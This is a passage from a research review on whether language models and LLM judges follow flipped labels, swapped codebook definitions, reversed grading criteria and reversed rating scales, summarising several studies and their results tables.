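Training on the flipped labels themselves has a much stronger effect. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, used a task in which a model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. They swapped "Yes" and "No" and compared three ways of teaching Gemma 2 27B, a model from 2024, the new answers:

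- putting examples in the prompt
- adjusting the model's parameters on the examples (fine-tuning)
- fine-tuning it on prompts that themselves contained examples

Examples in the prompt worked badly. Both kinds of fine-tuning worked much better, especially the third method. Telling the model as well that all answers were flipped improved both fine-tuned versions further.

With fewer than ten examples, plain fine-tuning scored higher on flipped labels than the two methods that put examples in the prompt, but only because the model was guessing and got about half the answers right. The other two methods led the model to solve the puzzle and give the true answer, which now counted as wrong. A low score on flipped labels can therefore mean that a model understands the task well.

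We learn less from fine-tuning about whether a model reads labels from a prompt, because fine-tuning changes the prior instead of setting evidence against it. A more relevant method is *symbol tuning*, from 2023. As Bornschein and colleagues describe it, developers train a model on many tasks with arbitrary labels in place of meaningful ones, so that it has to rely on the demonstrations. A symbol-tuned model would be a good way to test whether descriptions reverse more easily when training discourages reliance on the meaning of labels.

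### From labels to descriptions

There is good reason to doubt that these results carry over to descriptions, because a model can follow a flip in its labels without having anything it could put into words. Kossen and colleagues expect their findings to hold when models write freely, but they only measured the probabilities of labels. If the findings do hold, too few demonstrations or too much instruction tuning could explain why GPT-4o's descriptions didn't change.

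In the hotel review example, a model sees thirty flipped demonstrations and then a new review that mentions the floor and the small bathroom. One demonstration labeled "fake" also mentions a floor and a bathroom. If the model copies the label of the most similar demonstration, it will output "fake" and follow the flip without working out what the reviews labeled "fake" have in common. To describe the class, it would have to compare many reviews, pick out a feature and write that truthful reviews are the ones that gush about the anniversary, which contradicts most of what it has read about fake reviews.

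Some of the classification tasks have patterns that would be hard to describe even without swapped labels. Lu and colleagues gave models lists of sixteen numbers labelled by a hidden linear rule, which multiplies each number by its own weight and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. With 32 demonstrations, the largest Codex model's accuracy on new lists was 19 percentage points above chance. It seems unlikely that the model could have stated the sixteen weights. The patterns in the private messages are less hard to describe, but a model that can often tell which of two people wrote a message may not be able to list the habits that distinguish them.

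Some evidence also comes from inside the models. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* examined *function vectors*, the average outputs of particular parts of a network while it works through demonstrations of a task. Adding these vectors to the network's activations when the prompt contained no demonstrations made several models noticeably better at tasks such as naming a country's capital. On tasks such as detecting hate speech, the results were mixed, and one model got worse. At least for simple tasks, then, a model can carry what it gained from demonstrations as a set of numbers, without putting it into words.

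A model with a low following score in classification might still describe the swapped classes correctly. Most of these tests required the model to produce a label immediately, and *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* allowed only three tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning. If the model could write a few sentences first, it might notice, for example, that the enthusiastic reviews all carry the label "NEG", and then state the reversed pattern instead of following its prior.

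The two groups of experiments also differ in the strength of their patterns. Large models label the sentiment of about 90 per cent of film reviews correctly. If a pattern is right that often, 32 flipped demonstrations favour the reversed pattern by about 6 × 10^24 to 1, compared with about 11 to 1 for the jokes that GPT-4o described. Part of the gap between 0.84 and 0.03 may therefore come from the difference in tasks, and that part would remain even if GPT-4o had classified the jokes instead of describing them.

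To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to measure both abilities in one model with the same demonstrations. The experimenter would ask the model to label new reviews in one prompt and to describe the class in another, and a scorer would then apply the description to the same reviews. Each prompt would need versions with original, flipped and neutral labels. The new reviews should come from different hotels and writers than the demonstrations, so that copying the label of a similar review doesn't help much. It would be best to start with a strong pattern, such as sentiment.

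Suppose the labels then had a following score of 0.8 and the descriptions 0.1, even with neutral labels. The score for the labels would show that the model was using the pattern, even though it couldn't describe it in either direction. An experimenter who saw only the descriptions might conclude that the model had failed to find the pattern.

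## Swapped definitions and reversed grading criteria

When a model's description doesn't seem to reverse after a label flip, the error may come from the scorer that applies the description, because the scorer has priors too. An experimenter can test for this by giving a model a description that has been reversed or attached to the wrong label, then checking whether the model's judgements follow it. The model doesn't have to find a pattern in this test, because the prompt states the rule.

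The scorer limits what a flip test can detect. Suppose that after a flip a share d of the descriptions reverse completely and the rest stay the same. Let s be the scorer's own following score, measured on descriptions that are known to be reversed. The following score that the experimenter observes is then

d × s

If every description reverses but s is only 0.25, the observed score is 0.25, much as happened when GPT-3.5-Turbo applied the principles inferred from flipped AlpacaEval preferences. An observed score of 0.2 could mean that 80 per cent of the descriptions reversed and s was 0.25, or that 22 per cent reversed and s was 0.9.

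### Definitions under the wrong labels

Political scientists classify texts with a codebook, which contains a written definition of each category. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved every definition in a codebook to a different label. If the definition of a march now appears under "rally", for example, a model that follows the codebook should label a report of a march "rally". The texts came from three collections: US news reports about protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, labelled 1,000 texts from each collection under ten rearrangements of the definitions.

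| Collection | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Gave no valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Political violence | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

Of the answers that matched either the original or the swapped definitions, between 62 and 90 per cent matched the original ones. But in two of the datasets, most answers matched neither, so swapping the definitions seems to have confused Mistral more often than it led the model to follow the new ones.

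Some of these errors would have happened even without the swap. Under the ordinary codebook, Mistral's weighted F1 (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.64 for protests, 0.55 for political violence and 0.42 for manifestos, so it could not be expected to follow the new definitions for every text. But it followed them far less often than it gave the right label under the ordinary codebook.

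A larger model did not solve the problem. In a smaller test with 200 texts per collection and one rearrangement, Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, followed the new definition for 24.5 per cent of the texts in each of the protest and political violence collections. It kept the original label for 57 per cent of the protest texts and 45 per cent of the political violence texts. For the manifestos, it kept the original label about half the time and never followed the new definition.

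Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each collection with its original labels, which made both models more accurate under the ordinary codebook. Under the rearranged codebooks, both models kept the original label more often than before fine-tuning, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points across the three collections. They followed the new definitions less often for protests, and the only clear improvement was two points, for Llama on the manifestos. An experimenter who picks a scorer for its accuracy on ordinary labels may therefore pick one that is worse at applying a reversed description.

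#### Familiar and neutral names

The label names account for a good part of this resistance. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classify what one political actor does to another, such as threatening it or giving it aid. Weighted F1 was between 0.52 and 0.63, depending on the prompt, when they replaced the category names with placeholders such as LABEL_1 and kept the definitions. It fell to between 0.08 and 0.19 with the same types of prompt when they attached the familiar names to the wrong definitions.

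So these small models could apply the definitions reasonably well as long as the names didn't contradict them. The size of the drop is less certain, because He and colleagues left some of the original names in the instructions and definitions. When they swapped the definitions, they also kept the prompt's original examples of how to answer. Even a model that took the whole prompt into account would therefore have had conflicting guidance.

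#### A small drop and a refusal

A model from the GPT family gave a similar result. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tried every possible pairing of labels and definitions in four tasks, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured agreement with the original labels by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

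The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.83 on this task with the correct definitions and averaged 0.74 over the five wrong pairings. A model that always followed the definitions would have averaged slightly below zero over the wrong pairings, because most of its answers would no longer match the original labels. GPT-4's score fell by only about a tenth as much as that model's would have.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude from drops like this one that models rely heavily on the definitions they receive. The drops show that definitions have some effect, but a fall from 0.83 to 0.74 is much better evidence that the model relies on the usual meaning of the labels. GPT-4's score fell proportionally more on the other tasks, from 0.42 to 0.27 for hate speech and from 0.35 to 0.17 for posts about mental health. Some of those drops may come from confusion rather than from following the new definition,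 since a wrong answer lowers the score whether or not it fits that definition.

They also tried plainly false definitions, such as one that described a contradiction as a case in which the second sentence must be true. In the sentence task, GPT-4 detected the conflict and declined to answer, while the three smaller models answered anyway. The prompts in the five-task study gave models little opportunity to decline.

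### When demonstrations agree with the definitions

Mishra and colleagues also added demonstrations to the prompt, choosing the 8 to 20 labelled texts most similar to the one the model had to classify. They could then reassign the definitions, the labels on the demonstrations, or both. The table shows Mistral's weighted F1 after they reassigned every definition. The first column of scores measures agreement with the original labels, and the other two measure agreement with the new ones.

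| Collection | Nothing reassigned | Only the definitions reassigned | Definitions and demonstrations reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 0.677 | 0.023 | 0.497 |
| Political violence | 0.774 | 0.025 | 0.704 |
| Manifestos | 0.551 | 0.021 | 0.485 |

When the demonstrations kept their original labels, Mistral almost never followed the new definitions. When the demonstrations agreed with the new definitions, it followed them nearly as well as the original ones for political violence and manifestos, and somewhat less well for protests. So Mistral could give a text an unfamiliar label, but it did not do so based on a written definition alone.

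Written definitions can evidently counteract contrary examples much better when they support the usual meaning of the labels than when they oppose it. In another version, Mishra and colleagues exchanged only two labels in each collection, such as "protest" and "rally". When the prompt contained only relabelled demonstrations, Llama 3.3 70B switched 71 per cent of the affected answers for manifestos, 69 per cent for protests and 89 per cent for political violence. When the prompt also included the original codebook, it switched 9, 20 and 79 per cent. The codebook also listed the valid labels, so the definitions may not account for the whole drop.

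Replacing the familiar names with neutral identifiers helped here too, though not in every case. Two definitions were swapped and the demonstrations were left unchanged, so the demonstrations contradicted the definitions with either set of names. On protests, neutral names raised Mistral's F1 under the swapped definitions from 0.22 to 0.48 and Llama 70B's from 0.28 to 0.45. On political violence, both models gained only about 0.03.

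An experimenter who helped a scorer in the same way, by showing it examples that fit the reversed description, would no longer be measuring the description. For manifestos and political violence, Mishra and colleagues found that a simple program could get 74 to 93 per cent of Mistral's gain from demonstrations just by choosing the most common label among them. A scorer with such examples could therefore score well even if the description were useless.

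### Definitions that move a boundary

Models respond to a definition more readily when it widens or narrows a familiar idea than when it contradicts one. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models, mostly from 2024, detect toxic comments in five collections. In some prompts they replaced a collection's definition of toxicity with one written for another collection. A narrow definition might require an attack on someone's race, religion or gender, while a broad one covered any disruptive behaviour in an online game.

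The models adjusted in the expected direction. The share of comments they marked was about 12 percentage points too low with one narrow definition of hate speech, and 13 points too high with the definition from gaming. Their average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 per cent whichever definition they used, so it did not indicate that the definition was wrong for the data.

However, when a model had made a mistake without any definition or examples, adding them to the prompt corrected it only 34.8 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 20.8 per cent when the model had been more than 90 per cent confident in the mistake. This lower rate is discouraging for flip tests, because to follow a reversed description, a scorer must change the answers it is most sure of, such as that a hostile comment is unhealthy.

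### Reversed grading criteria

Grading offers a more direct test, because an experimenter can reverse a criterion without changing any label. In September 2026, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. They took 1,000 conversations, each with an answer and a criterion, had Mistral-7B reverse each criterion, and inspected the pairs of criteria by hand. A judge decided whether each answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one.

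The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024. Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose names appear on the results, only wrote the answers.

| Verdicts on the original and reversed criteria | Answers by Gemma 7B | Answers by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict changed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| The answer failed both | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| The answer met both | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Bagaria and colleagues count every unchanged verdict as a failure to respond to the criterion, which gives failure rates of 83.2 and 67.8 per cent. Whether this is fair depends on how the criterion is reversed. Suppose the original is "tells the patient to keep taking the medicine". If the reversed version is "does not tell the patient to keep taking the medicine", every answer meets exactly one of the two, so the verdict should always change. But if it is "tells the patient to stop taking the medicine",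 an answer that never mentions the medicine meets neither, so the verdict should stay the same.

In nearly all the unchanged verdicts, the answer failed both the criterion and its reversal. Few answers met both, which is an error under either kind of reversal. The judge's true error rate on Gemma's answers could therefore lie between about 1 per cent and 83 per cent, depending on how many of the 824 answers marked as failing both really did. The judge may also have been too strict. About 91 per cent of its verdicts on Gemma's answers were failures, whereas half should have been if the reversed criteria were exact negations.

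A companion test suggests that the judge was weak even without reversal. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge got both right in only 37.7 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. In 17.8 per cent it got both wrong, passing the bad answer and failing the good one. Mistral-7B may have written some of the answers badly, although Bagaria and colleagues checked these by hand too. In either case, we can't learn much about whether priors prevent a model from applying a reversed criterion if it has this much trouble with an ordinary one.

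#### Good and bad rubrics

In an experiment in *C2*, small judges clearly did respond to their criteria. Before developing their method, the researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters to reason about a pair of answers and choose the better one. They tested both on 300 difficult pairs in which the worse answer had the more attractive style. Before this training, each model wrote several rubrics per pair, and GPT-5 rated how well each rubric captured the request and distinguished the better answer from the worse.

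| Rubric | Judge based on Tulu 3 8B | Judge based on Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The judges used the rubrics they were given. When the researchers separated the good rubrics from the bad ones, the gap between the two groups was 19 points for one judge and 25 for the other. A random rubric made almost no difference because most of the rubrics contained little that could change a verdict.

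The bad rubrics were vague or irrelevant rather than reversed, so a judge could follow them without rewarding an answer for being rude or wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the results with swapped definitions, but it does rule out the simplest explanation for them, that written criteria have no effect on small models.

### Newer and larger judges

Most of the judges and annotators above are small models, and nearly all are from 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence on stronger models comes from *Judging Against the Reference* by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026). The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and has to decide whether the candidate matches the reference. The researchers replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as a different person's name. Half of the candidates matched the new reference and half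 matched the old one. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on science questions with randomly swapped references.

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, without reasoning | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every candidate would be right half the time. GPT-4o scored 49.8 per cent, about what we'd expect if it rejected false answers because they were false and true ones because they didn't match the reference. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that the worst errors came from candidates that matched the swapped reference. When they used references that agreed with a judge's own wrong answers, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. The judges could therefore do the task, but failed when the reference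 contradicted what they had learned.

GPT-5, released in 2025, largely avoided this problem. Its accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets of questions. Reasoning seems to be part of why, because the Qwen3 model that reasoned at length before answering lost far fewer points than the one that did not. Size alone didn't help, and neither did prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or gave more detailed instructions.

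The five-task study used GPT-4o as its scorer. GPT-4o did respond to misleading descriptions there, but Lee and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the flips with a stronger scorer, even for the same descriptions.

#### Reversed scales

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten frontier models rate the sentiment of 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. They then reversed the scale in both the instructions and the 25 demonstrations, so that 5 meant "very negative" instead of "very positive". A model that ignored the change and gave the same numbers as before would have reversed the meaning of every rating except the neutral ones. Only 8.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's ratings changed meaning, and no model exceeded 19.5 per cent.

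Even these changes are not all due to the reversal, since a model may give a different rating when it sees the same prompt twice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by having seven judges grade answers on an ordinary scale, on a reversed one where 1 meant "excellent", and on the ordinary scale again. When GPT-5.4 graded summaries, 81.9 per cent of its grades had the same meaning on the reversed scale, compared with 86.2 per cent when it repeated the task on the ordinary scale. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 80.8 and 97.7 per cent. The reversal therefore reduced agreement about four times as much for Gemma as for GPT-5.4.

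Bagaria and colleagues had no such baseline for their reversed medical criteria. They ran their judge at a temperature of 1, at which answers vary a good deal, so some verdicts may have changed by chance.

GPT-5.4 was less consistent on a ten-point scale. When it graded conversations, agreement fell from 74.4 per cent between repeated runs to 58.9 per cent after the reversal. The drop may partly reflect small differences in grades, because Kim and colleagues counted a 7 and an 8 as a disagreement.

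Reversing a scale is a milder test than flipping labels, however, because the best summary stays the same and only its score changes. In a flip test, if the reversed description of truthful reviews is "gushes about the occasion", the scorer must mark a review as truthful because of a feature that it associates with fakes. Swapped references also contradict the answers the judge would otherwise accept, but the judge only has to compare two short answers, and applying a class description usually takes more interpretation.

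Stronger models still make mistakes with ordinary criteria of that kind. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested frontier models on detailed rubrics for research reports and programming tasks, and found their verdicts substantially noisy. Small changes to the prompt affected the weaker models most. Nobody appears to have tested a frontier model on reversed quality criteria, using exact negations and a repeated run for comparison, so s is still unknown for today's best scorers.
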